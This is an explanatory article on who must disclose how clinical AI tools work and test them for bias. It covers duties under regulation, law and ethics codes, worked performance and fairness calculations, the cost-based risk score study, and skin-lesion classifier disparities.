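# Legal and ethical duties of clinical AI developers and practitioners on transparency and bias evaluation

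## Clinical AI, the people responsible for it and the kinds of duty they have

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and that doctors, nurses and hospitals use to diagnose, treat or monitor patients or to document their care. Examples include programs that estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, mark suspected bleeding on a brain scan, or turn a recorded consultation into a written note. Two recurring questions in the law and ethics of the field are who must disclose how a tool works, and to whom, and who must check that it works as well for one group of patients as for another. The answers come from statutes, court decisions, medical ethics and non-binding guidance.

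### Predictive and generative tools

A predictive tool outputs a score, a category or an alert. One example is software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat within hours. It scans each patient's vital signs and laboratory results in the electronic health record and alerts staff when the estimated risk passes a set level. A generative tool outputs new text or images. A typical one records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor has to correct and sign.

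Predictive and generative tools fail in different ways. A hospital can compare sepsis alerts with what happened to the patients afterwards and count the hits and misses. A drafted note has no single correct version, and its worst error may be a symptom the patient never mentioned or an omitted allergy. Ko (2026) therefore lists separate controls for each type of tool. The controls for predictive tools include an exact definition of what the tool predicts and how far ahead, the alert threshold, and the number of alerts staff have to handle. The controls for generative tools include limits on the task, a way to trace each statement to its source, and a human check of the output.

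Predictive and generative AI are both now common in US hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic health record, up from 66% a year earlier, according to ASTP, the health-technology policy office of the US health department. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reported from a survey of 2,174 hospitals that 31.5% used generative AI in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 86% of hospitals in larger systems use predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

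### From design to bedside

Control of a tool is split between three parties. The developer builds it and decides what it is for. The deployer, usually a hospital or health system, puts it into use. The practitioner is the licensed professional who uses its output in caring for a patient. Developer and deployer are usually different bodies: of the US hospitals with predictive AI, 80% used models from the vendor of their health record system, Becker's Hospital Review reports. But a hospital that builds its own model is both. A company that adapts another firm's general language model into a note-writing product is the developer of that product. (The World Health Organization uses a different word. In WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), its guidance on generative models, such a company is a "provider", and "developer" means the firm that trained the general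 model.)

With the sepsis alert, the developer has nearly all the knowledge and power at the design stage. It must decide what counts as sepsis in the training data, and diagnosis codes, antibiotic orders and laboratory criteria each identify somewhat different patients. If the chosen measure is a poor proxy for the illness, the result is label bias. The developer also chooses whose records to train the model on, and if some groups are scarce or absent, the result is representation bias. A hospital that buys the product cannot see either choice unless the developer discloses it.

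The developer then tests the model. Internal validation, as *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls it, uses patients from the same source as the training data, while external validation uses patients from elsewhere. Models that do well in internal validation often do worse in external validation, which remains rare. At this stage the developer still decides what to test and, except where regulation requires disclosure, what to publish.

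At the point of purchase, the hospital knows more than the developer about its own patients, wards and staffing, but it lacks the history of the model. The hospital decides whether to buy the tool, where to switch it on, who receives the alerts and, if the product allows it, how high to set the threshold. It can also test the tool on its own patients before and during use, which is called local validation. WHO accordingly says that a deployer who has clear warning that a tool does not suit a setting, and uses it there anyway, should be held responsible for the harm. According to Healthcare Dive, among US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 82% reported evaluating it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% reported monitoring or evaluating it after launch. These figures are self-reported, and a "yes" could mean anything from a full study to a brief look at the vendor's materials.

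A nurse or doctor at the bedside sees the alert and perhaps a few of the measurements behind it. The practitioner also knows things about the patient that are not in the record, such as that the racing heart began after a walk down the corridor. He or she can order a blood test, start antibiotics or dismiss the alert, but rarely knows how the developer defined sepsis or whether the tool misses more cases in some groups than in others. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output uncritically, makes this worse. So does alert fatigue, in which staff who have seen too many false alarms stop responding to real ones.

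The work continues after launch because laboratory methods, treatments and the mix of patients change, and a tool's performance can drift with them. The practitioner notices single errors, the hospital holds the records that would reveal a pattern, and the developer controls the update. Unless someone is responsible for coordinating their work, a decline can go unnoticed. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this kind of gap an "accountability vacuum", and adds that the term does not mean that law is wholly absent. Many rules exist, but it is often unclear which party must do which job.

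### Four sources of duty

Statutes, and the regulations that agencies make under them, bind the parties they name, and public authorities enforce them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces medical device law in the United States, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) does so in the United Kingdom. Duties under device law depend on what the developer intends the tool to do. Si and colleagues expect the sepsis alert to be a Class II device in the United States (the middle of three risk classes), Class IIb in the European Union, and Class IIa or IIb in Great Britain. A simple calculator of ten-year heart attack risk could fall outside US device regulation and still be Class IIa in the European Union. Si and colleagues offer these as illustrations, because the actual classification depends on the exact claims a developer makes. Consumer protection and anti-discrimination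 statutes can also apply to clinical AI, and attorneys general and civil rights offices enforce those.

Negligence and product liability law also impose duties, but no agency enforces them. They are enforced only if an injured patient sues and has enough evidence to connect the injury to the tool. A court then decides whether a doctor or hospital failed to take reasonable care, or whether the product was defective.

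Professional codes bind practitioners. For example, WMA (2025), the statement on AI in medical care that the World Medical Association adopted in October 2025, sets out a "physician-in-the-loop" principle. It requires a licensed physician to review AI outputs before they shape care, and final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment always lies with the physician. The association cannot discipline individual doctors, but licensing boards can, because statutes give them power over the license to practice. In the United States, the boards' common reference is FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards. The policy holds physicians accountable for how they apply AI and for the outcomes, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines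 Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024). Its 69 member boards, not the federation itself, license and discipline physicians, as Sherman (2026) notes in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*. The boards are still developing their rules for AI. In May 2026 the federation formed a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for them, according to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026).

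Medical boards can suspend doctors but have no similar power over software companies. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects that because no software holds a medical license, clinicians remain exposed to professional liability while AI companies try to avoid an equivalent.

The remaining kind of duty comes from voluntary frameworks, which are the most detailed of the four on transparency and bias. They include WHO's guidance, reporting guidelines for researchers, and the good-practice principles that regulators publish alongside their binding rules. Nobody enforces these frameworks directly, and Si and colleagues note that no independent body currently assesses compliance with WHO's guidance. However, a hospital can make a voluntary standard contractually binding on a developer by writing it into a purchase contract. WHO suggests that governments without a capable regulator use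 public procurement in this way.

A text's wording is a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. The World Medical Association writes that AI systems "must" undergo health equity assessments before clinical use, but developers don't break the law simply by ignoring the association. A hospital that never tests its sepsis alert separately on men and women departs from WHO's recommendations and the association's ethical standards. Whether it also breaks a statute depends on the country and the year, and a court would consider whether it was negligent only after a patient was harmed.

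### The principles behind the duties

WHO set out its general framework in 2021, after consulting 20 experts. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, also published the full text as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), which it labels informative, not mandatory. WHO starts from four requirements that it regards as uncontroversial: avoid harming others, promote their well-being where possible, treat everyone fairly, and respect people's informed choices about their own lives. Medical ethics has long used the same four under the names non-maleficence, beneficence, justice and autonomy. WHO derives six principles for AI from them, covering autonomy, safety and well-being, transparency, accountability, equity and sustainability.

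Almost anyone could agree with principles this general. The ITU edition is more useful where it turns them into tasks. To avoid harm, it says, funders, developers and users have a continuous duty to measure how a tool performs and whether it harms particular patients or groups. For justice, it calls for tests broad enough to reveal differences by race, ethnicity, gender and age, and for developers to oversample a group that is scarce in the data if the tool would otherwise serve it worse. To respect patients' choices, it says doctors should cover the use of machine learning when they ask for consent. It also holds institutions accountable for decisions made with the algorithms they use, even if they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms produce their results.

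The frameworks differ on accountability. WHO was concerned that when many people build and use a tool, none of them would take responsibility for its problems. It proposed collective responsibility, in which everyone involved in developing and deploying the tool is responsible regardless of intention or control. The WMA also wants responsibility and legal liability shared, in proportion to each party's role, but insists that the physician keep the final decision and final responsibility for it. This gives the patient one identifiable person to turn to. But it also places final responsibility on the party who knows least about how the tool was developed, which is a strong reason to require the other parties to disclose what they know.

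### Transparency to whom

In *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device reaches relevant audiences clearly. This information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. The document's principles are again good practice, not binding rules.

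Regulators, deployers, practitioners and patients need different information about a clinical AI tool. Regulators have to judge whether the developer's evidence is sound, and WHO suggests that they may need source code, data inputs and model weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets), which few hospitals could use. Deployers need to know which patients the developer trained and tested the tool on, how it performed, which groups the data underrepresent, and how to run a local test. A model card, a structured summary of a tool's purpose, training data, tested performance and limits, is mainly useful to deployers. Practitioners need a much shorter explanation, at the right moment, of what an alert means, how often it is wrong and when to distrust it. The three regulators therefore suggest on-screen warnings at high-risk steps. Patients need to know, in plain language, what part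 AI plays in their care and that it can err. The WMA accepts that full technical understanding is often impractical, and in those cases would let patients consent based on justified trust in physicians, institutions and regulators.

A developer can inform one audience well and still fail another. For example, a thorough file submitted to the regulator does not help a nurse on a night shift, and a notice in the waiting room does not give a hospital the information it needs to decide whether to buy the system.

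Disclosure also differs from explanation. Disclosure describes the tool in general, for example that it was trained on the records of three city hospitals and misses one sepsis case in five. An explanation covers a single output, such as why a particular patient triggered an alert at 3 a.m. Common explanation methods rank the inputs, so the screen might show a falling blood pressure and a high white cell count. Clinicians have reason to want explanations. Wubineh, Deriba and Gemeda (2026), in *Ethical concerns and strategies for implementing artificial intelligence in healthcare*, reviewed 22 empirical studies and found that doctors struggle to explain the results of opaque tools to their patients. But a ranking of inputs is weak evidence that the output is right. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, stress that such methods show which variables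 influenced a prediction and do not prove that the model is correct or fair. To learn whether a tool works for a given group, someone has to test it on many patients from that group and measure how often it is right.

### Measuring performance

Suppose a hospital runs the sepsis alert on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 go on to develop sepsis. The numbers are invented.

| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
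|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag (810 of 900, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it does flag (90 of 900, or 10%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (80 of 170, or 47%), so a nurse who answers one of these alerts is slightly more likely than not to find no sepsis.

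Accuracy alone does not show most of this. The tool is right about 890 of the 1,000 patients, so its accuracy is 89%. A program that never raised an alert would be right about 900, an accuracy of 90%.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. On a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 16 of the 20 and 98 of the other 980, so only 14% of its alerts would be right. This is one reason a figure from the developer's test site cannot replace local validation.

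Calibration concerns the risk estimate, not the alert. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk develop the condition. A tool can rank patients correctly and still be badly calibrated, for instance by giving everyone twice their true risk.

The simplest subgroup evaluation splits the same 1,000 patients into two groups, such as two age bands or two ethnic groups.

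| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Developed sepsis | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| False alerts | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 87.5% | 50% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 49% | 36% | 47% |
| Average predicted risk | 10.5% | 8% | 10% |
| Actual rate of sepsis | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The tool's overall sensitivity is 80%, but it misses one case in eight in group A and half of all cases in group B. Overall calibration is misleading too. The average predicted risk across all patients matches the actual rate exactly, but only because an overestimate in group A cancels an underestimate in group B. Specificity is the same in both groups, so a hospital that checked only for false alarms would find nothing wrong.

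Small groups make such findings uncertain. With 20 sepsis cases in group B, the data are compatible with a true sensitivity of roughly 27% to 73%. For group A, with 80 cases, the range is about 78% to 94%. The gap here is wide enough to be clear despite that uncertainty, but a smaller one would not be, and a single hospital may never see enough patients from a minority group to determine on its own whether such a gap is real.

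The table cannot show why the tool fails group B, and the remedy is not obvious. A lower alert threshold for that group would catch more of its cases but also cause more false alarms. Where groups differ in how common the illness is, making them equal on one measure can make them unequal on another. Si and colleagues warn that some modeling strategies meant to reduce inequalities have made them worse, and advise developers to justify any correction case by case.

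## A risk score that used cost as a measure of illness

A subgroup evaluation compares a tool's predictions with a recorded outcome, so it can be no better than that outcome. In October 2019, *Science* published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues of a commercial risk score that performed well when judged by one outcome and badly when judged by another. The score predicted what patients would cost, but hospitals used it to identify sick patients. The researchers had material that outsiders rarely get: the score's inputs and outputs, the quantity its developer had chosen to predict, and records of the patients' health.

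### What the study found

Hospitals used the score to fill "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to choose which patients to offer a place. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

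The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctor to consider whether they would benefit.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia at the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate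 from earlier trials and long-term studies that these two gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

They then simulated a selection without the gap by swapping Black patients below the threshold with White patients above it who had fewer chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The percentage of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better score is unlikely to produce that large an increase, because the swap uses patients' actual illnesses, which a real score has to predict. When the researchers trained a new model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of the patients in its top 3% were Black.

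### How predicting cost produced the gap

The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of need.

Spending usually rises with need, since sick people get more care. But patients generate costs only when they receive care, and Black patients in the sample received less of it than equally sick White patients. Their care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than that of White patients with the same specific illnesses. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

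Lack of insurance cannot explain this, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers that come with poverty, such as poor transport and the demands of work and child care, as well as distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or White doctor. Those assigned a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

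A model trained on such records reproduces the pattern. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions, but one struggles to get to specialist appointments. That patient's claims show fewer procedures and lower past costs, so the model predicts lower future costs. The prediction is probably right, but it places the patient further down the list for help. Leaving race out doesn't prevent this, because the claims history already reflects the unequal care. In a 2020 *Nature* essay, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus argue that most data carry traces of past bias, so a modeler who tries to remove every biased input must either discard nearly everything or keep biased data.

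The score was well calibrated for cost in both Black and White patients, so checking it against cost would have revealed almost no problem, even though it was badly calibrated for illness. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

This is label bias. More data might correct representation bias, but it would not have helped here, because the records of another 100,000 Black patients would have shown the same low spending.

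### Changing the target

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three models on the same patients and inputs, again excluding race. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

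| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified expensive patients and sick patients reasonably well. They differed far more in the share of selected patients who were Black, which nearly doubled between the first row and the last.

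After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which repeated it on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. The developer found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and training method but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, in a test on stored data. Adding an improved target to the product remained a goal for a later version, and the study does not report a change in who received care.

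### The developer's reply and the regulators' letter

The study did not name the product. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. Optum replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". According to a *Nature* news report copied in the AI Incident Database, Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", saying that the model was only one of many elements used to choose patients and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. In another statement, quoted by Healthcare Finance News, Optum said developers and users should continually review such algorithms and supplement them with socio-economic data.

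The company correctly said that its model predicted cost well, which nobody had disputed. Its point about doctors is more important, and the study has some evidence on it. Doctors at this hospital corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have given 26.9%.

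The hospital also contributed to the problem. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it, since good practice combines several kinds of information. Burghard also described the product as a rules-based system and not AI, but a bad target causes the same harm in either kind of system. Under the hospital's process, a high score alone could identify a patient for the program. But Obermeyer and colleagues describe the score's stated goal as predicting complex health needs, and the developer found the same gap far beyond one hospital when it replicated the analysis. Agyei uses the case as an example of responsibility that nobody had clearly allocated.

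New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner responded at once, writing to UnitedHealth's chief executive on October 25, 2019. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, and extended the demand to any other data analytics program with the same fault. They wrote that the algorithm "appears to inherently prioritize white patients" because it relies on past spending. Fierce Healthcare reports that they called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reports that they also said state law bars insurers from relying on a discriminatory algorithm.

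The letter put the burden of proof on the developer, which had the data. But it was the first step of an investigation, not a ruling, and it relied on state law. Whether federal anti-discrimination law applies to a score that never uses race is a separate question.

### Justifying the target before testing accuracy

Even a careful, honest test by race could have led Optum to approve its score. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed conventional validity checks because it is well measured and the model predicts it reliably. It adds that such failures can go unnoticed if ethical review begins only after training and validation. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) likewise argues that an algorithm can pass fairness tests and still predict the wrong quantity. Developers should therefore justify their choice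 of what to predict before they report the model's accuracy.

Such a justification would include the decision the score is meant to inform, what the model actually predicts, and the patients for whom that prediction might be a poor guide to the decision. The search for such patients should extend beyond race. Obermeyer (2024) pointed out in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, that poorer, rural and less-educated patients also get less care than they need, so a cost target disadvantages them as well.

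Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programs such as Medicare use their buying power to demand this. A developer whose product predicts cost should not be allowed to claim it predicts "health needs", as many then did. An evaluator should also test the predictions on independent data, overall and in protected groups. None of this requires access to the model's code, so the developer can keep its trade secrets. These proposals were not law. Obermeyer also has an interest in them because he co-founded a company that evaluates algorithms this way, though it offers the service free with charitable funding.

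Cost is the right target when an insurer sets premiums or reserves, because it needs to know what its members will spend. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes this use from choosing people who would benefit from extra care, for which predicted spending alone may be inappropriate. A model that is sound for setting premiums can be unfair when used to choose patients, so the developer has to justify the target for a stated use.

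Comparing targets can require little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests the AEquity method on the same choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. It reports that a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased target.

A count of diagnosed conditions leaves out undiagnosed illness, so it too can understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. Because no target is perfect, developers should have reasons for the one they choose and disclose that choice to the hospitals that will rely on it.

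### Why "test for bias" does not name one test

Even with a good target, the evaluator still has to choose a measure. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out four candidates in a study of scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They carry over directly to medicine:

- Calibration: patients with the same score are equally likely to have the condition, whatever their group.
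- Predictive parity: the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is the same in each group.
- Error rate balance: the false positive rate and the sensitivity are the same in each group.
- Statistical parity: the tool flags the same share of each group.

Each sounds like a reasonable definition of fairness, but a tool usually cannot meet all of them. Chouldechova showed this with a formula that links the false positive rate (FPR) to the prevalence of the condition, p:

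**FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity**

The formula follows from counting patients. Prevalence (p) times sensitivity gives the share of all patients who are ill and flagged. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV) / PPV, the number of false alerts per correct one, gives the share who are healthy and flagged. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who are healthy, gives the false positive rate.

A tool could have a PPV of 50% and a sensitivity of 80% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients whose only difference is that the condition affects 20% of one and 10% of the other.

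| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 80 |
| False alerts | 160 | 80 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.9% |

Healthy people in the first group are more than twice as likely to get a false positive. The tool is fair when judged by PPV and sensitivity but unfair when judged by false positive rates, so two evaluators can disagree about its fairness without either making a mistake.

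Any fix creates another inequality between the groups. If the developer raises the second group's false positive rate to 20% and keeps sensitivity at 80%, false alerts in that group rise from 80 to 180, and only 31% of its alerts are correct. If the developer lowers the first group's rate to 8.9% and keeps PPV at 50%, sensitivity there must fall to about 36%, so the tool misses nearly two-thirds of the sick patients in that group. The conflict disappears only if prevalence is the same in both groups or the tool makes no false alerts.

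Chouldechova was writing about a real dispute of this kind, over a reoffending score called COMPAS. The news organization ProPublica had accused the score of bias because its error rates differed between Black and White defendants. The score's developer answered that its predictive values were equal, and both were right about the numbers. Recorded reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White defendants, so equal predictive values made unequal error rates unavoidable.

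Prevalence also depends on the records. If doctors miss a condition more often in one group, that group's recorded prevalence will be too low, and every measure that uses those diagnoses will also be wrong. The formula describes how the measures relate to one another and cannot show whether the underlying label is sound.

### Choosing a measure in medicine

Which measure to compare across groups depends largely on what a high-risk flag leads to. Chouldechova analyzed cases in which the flag brings a harsher penalty, and noted that in other settings it brings a benefit. In a care management program, a flag brings help, so the patients wronged are the sick ones who aren't flagged, which is a reason to compare sensitivity. If a flag leads to a biopsy or a drug with serious side effects, healthy patients have more to lose, and false positive rates matter more.

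A sepsis alert needs both kinds of check. Sensitivity comes first because a missed case can kill. But a hospital also has reason to compare positive predictive value, because alert fatigue can set in if most alerts for one group are false.

Calibration matters most when people act on the number itself, for instance when a doctor and patient decide whether a predicted risk justifies years of preventive medication. It also suits setting priorities among patients. Obermeyer and colleagues chose it because the hospital gave priority by score, so patients with equal scores should have had equal need. However, a tool can be calibrated for a group and still distinguish poorly between its sicker and healthier members. If a group's records are sparse, the tool may give nearly everyone in it the group's average risk, which is correct on average but doesn't identify the sickest members.

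Statistical parity needs no outcome data, which helps when the outcome is suspect. In medicine it is usually a poor guide, because illness is often more common in one group than in another. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the program threshold, so an evaluator who looked only at the shares selected would have wrongly concluded that the cost-based score favored them.

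Comparing sensitivity also has a weakness, because it cannot detect bias in the recorded outcome itself. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a lender that gives equal treatment to everyone who would repay a loan, although discrimination at work may already have made repayment harder for some people. Similarly, a score could find high-cost Black and White patients equally well and still overlook Black patients whose illness had never generated high costs.

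The best practice is to report several measures, and to choose the primary one and explain the choice before seeing the results. A hospital that asks a developer "Have you tested for bias?" can learn very little from a truthful yes. It should ask which outcome, measure and threshold the developer used, and which groups were compared.

### Cost-based targets since 2019

The practice continued after the study. In February 2024, Obermeyer told the Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He also testified that it was unclear whether the Optum algorithm was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*.

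Medicaid is the US public insurance program for people on low incomes. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) write that Medicaid care management programs typically select about 3% to 5% of members, using scores that predict either future cost or future emergency and hospital visits. A score that predicts visits doesn't use cost, but it still measures the care patients received rather than how ill they were, so it may share some of the weakness of cost.

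Sheth and colleagues also object to risk scores in general, including those that measure illness well, because the sickest patient is not always the one a care manager can help. A comatose patient on a ventilator will cost a great deal and gain little from a phone call, while someone who has just started insulin may gain a lot. The 2019 study had made the same point, noting that hospitals assume the neediest patients will benefit most.

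To test an alternative, the researchers followed 9,266 patients in Washington State. Some clinics kept ranking patients by predicted risk, while others switched to ranking them by how much the program was likely to reduce their emergency and hospital visits. The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer such visits per 1,000 member-months (one member enrolled for one month), with similar effects across racial groups. The result is promising but not conclusive, because the clinics were not assigned at random and several of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that delivered the program. Both rankings also covered only the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, so patients whom the risk score had missed were still excluded.

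Cost prediction remains standard in insurance payment, where cost is the intended target. According to *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026), Medicare uses a score built from age, sex and diagnoses to adjust payments for more than 65 million people. Shenfeld and colleagues built a machine learning model that predicts cost much more accurately than the current score. It also placed more Black and Hispanic members in the lowest tenth of predicted cost (15.8% and 22.9%, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under the current score), and they say the effects on equity still need clarifying. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* notes that only a few proposed payment models try to fit spending well for marginalized groups as well as overall. If a hospital used a more accurate cost model to choose patients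 for extra care, the added accuracy could rank underserved patients even lower.

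## Skin images and who is missing from medical data

The cost-based risk score had the wrong target. Software that classifies photographs of skin lesions usually has a better one, whether the lesion is cancer, which a biopsy can determine. However, most of the photographs used to develop this software show light skin, a problem called representation bias. More data can reduce this bias, but only if someone pays to collect them and patients from the underrepresented groups agree to contribute.

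A lesion classifier is trained on thousands of labeled photographs to reduce its average error. If 2% of the photographs show dark skin, the model can do badly on all of them and still have a low average error. The developer then sets a threshold for calling a lesion malignant, often using images from the same sources, so that choice is also based mostly on light skin. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* that a shortage of data weakens both the tool and the testing of it. A developer without images of dark skin may therefore build a worse tool for these patients and be unable to detect the problem.

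*Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* reports that current models rely heavily on a few public archives with few images of dark skin. According to *FEDD* (2023), Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of nearly 17,000 images that researchers often use to test fairness, has 3.6 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin, and more than 30% of its disease labels are wrong. *Lack of transparency and potential bias in artificial intelligence data sets* (2021), a review of the field, could not fully assess how diverse the patients were because many datasets included too little description.

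### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, built a test set called Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) to measure the problem. They searched ten years of records at Stanford's clinics for patients who described themselves as Black and had had a lesion biopsied, so every photograph came with a laboratory diagnosis. They then paired each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin. Where possible, the two lesions had the same diagnosis, dated from the same three-year period, and came from patients of the same gender and similar age. Without this matching, a difference between the groups might have come from their diseases rather than their skin tone.

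The researchers sorted patients by Fitzpatrick type, a six-step scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). This first version had 440 images: 208 of types I and II, 25 of types III and IV, and 207 of types V and VI. The light-skin group included 49 cancers and the dark-skin group 48.

They compared three classifiers on the images by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

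| Classifier | AUC on its original test images | AUC on all DDI images | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three classifiers also did far worse on light skin, so skin tone does not explain most of the drop in performance. Doctors rarely biopsy a plainly harmless lesion, so the test set contains many ambiguous ones. It also includes rare diseases that seldom appeared in the classifiers' training data.

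The difference by skin tone is clearest in sensitivity. At thresholds set on earlier data, ModelDerm detected 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin. DeepDerm detected 69% (about 34 of 49) and 23% (about 11 of 48). DeepDerm's gap is too large to be chance, since its true sensitivity is plausibly between roughly 55% and 82% on light skin and between 12% and 37% on dark skin. HAM 10000 detected only 4% of all the cancers, so its threshold was useless on these images. When the researchers excluded rare diseases, DeepDerm's gap remained, at 71% against 31%, but ModelDerm's shrank to 41% against 28%, which could be chance. ModelDerm was trained on images of both Asian and White patients, and the other two mostly on images of White patients.

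*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022) used 656 images. The version published in *Science Advances* added the finding that dermatologists also did worse on dark skin, which matters because they often supply the labels from which classifiers learn. It also found that further training on the diverse images closed the gap in classifier performance between light and dark skin. In the first version, three training methods designed to even out performance without new images had failed to do so. However, all the DDI images came from one hospital system, so the improvement might not hold elsewhere.

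### Whether the gap persists

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled studies published from 2020 to 2025 and found an AUC of 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. This gap is much smaller than DeepDerm's, but it comes from only the six of 18 studies that reported results by skin tone. Developers who measure the gap may also be the ones who have worked to reduce it. The AUC differed about as much by setting, from 0.90 in specialist clinics to 0.81 with smartphone images.

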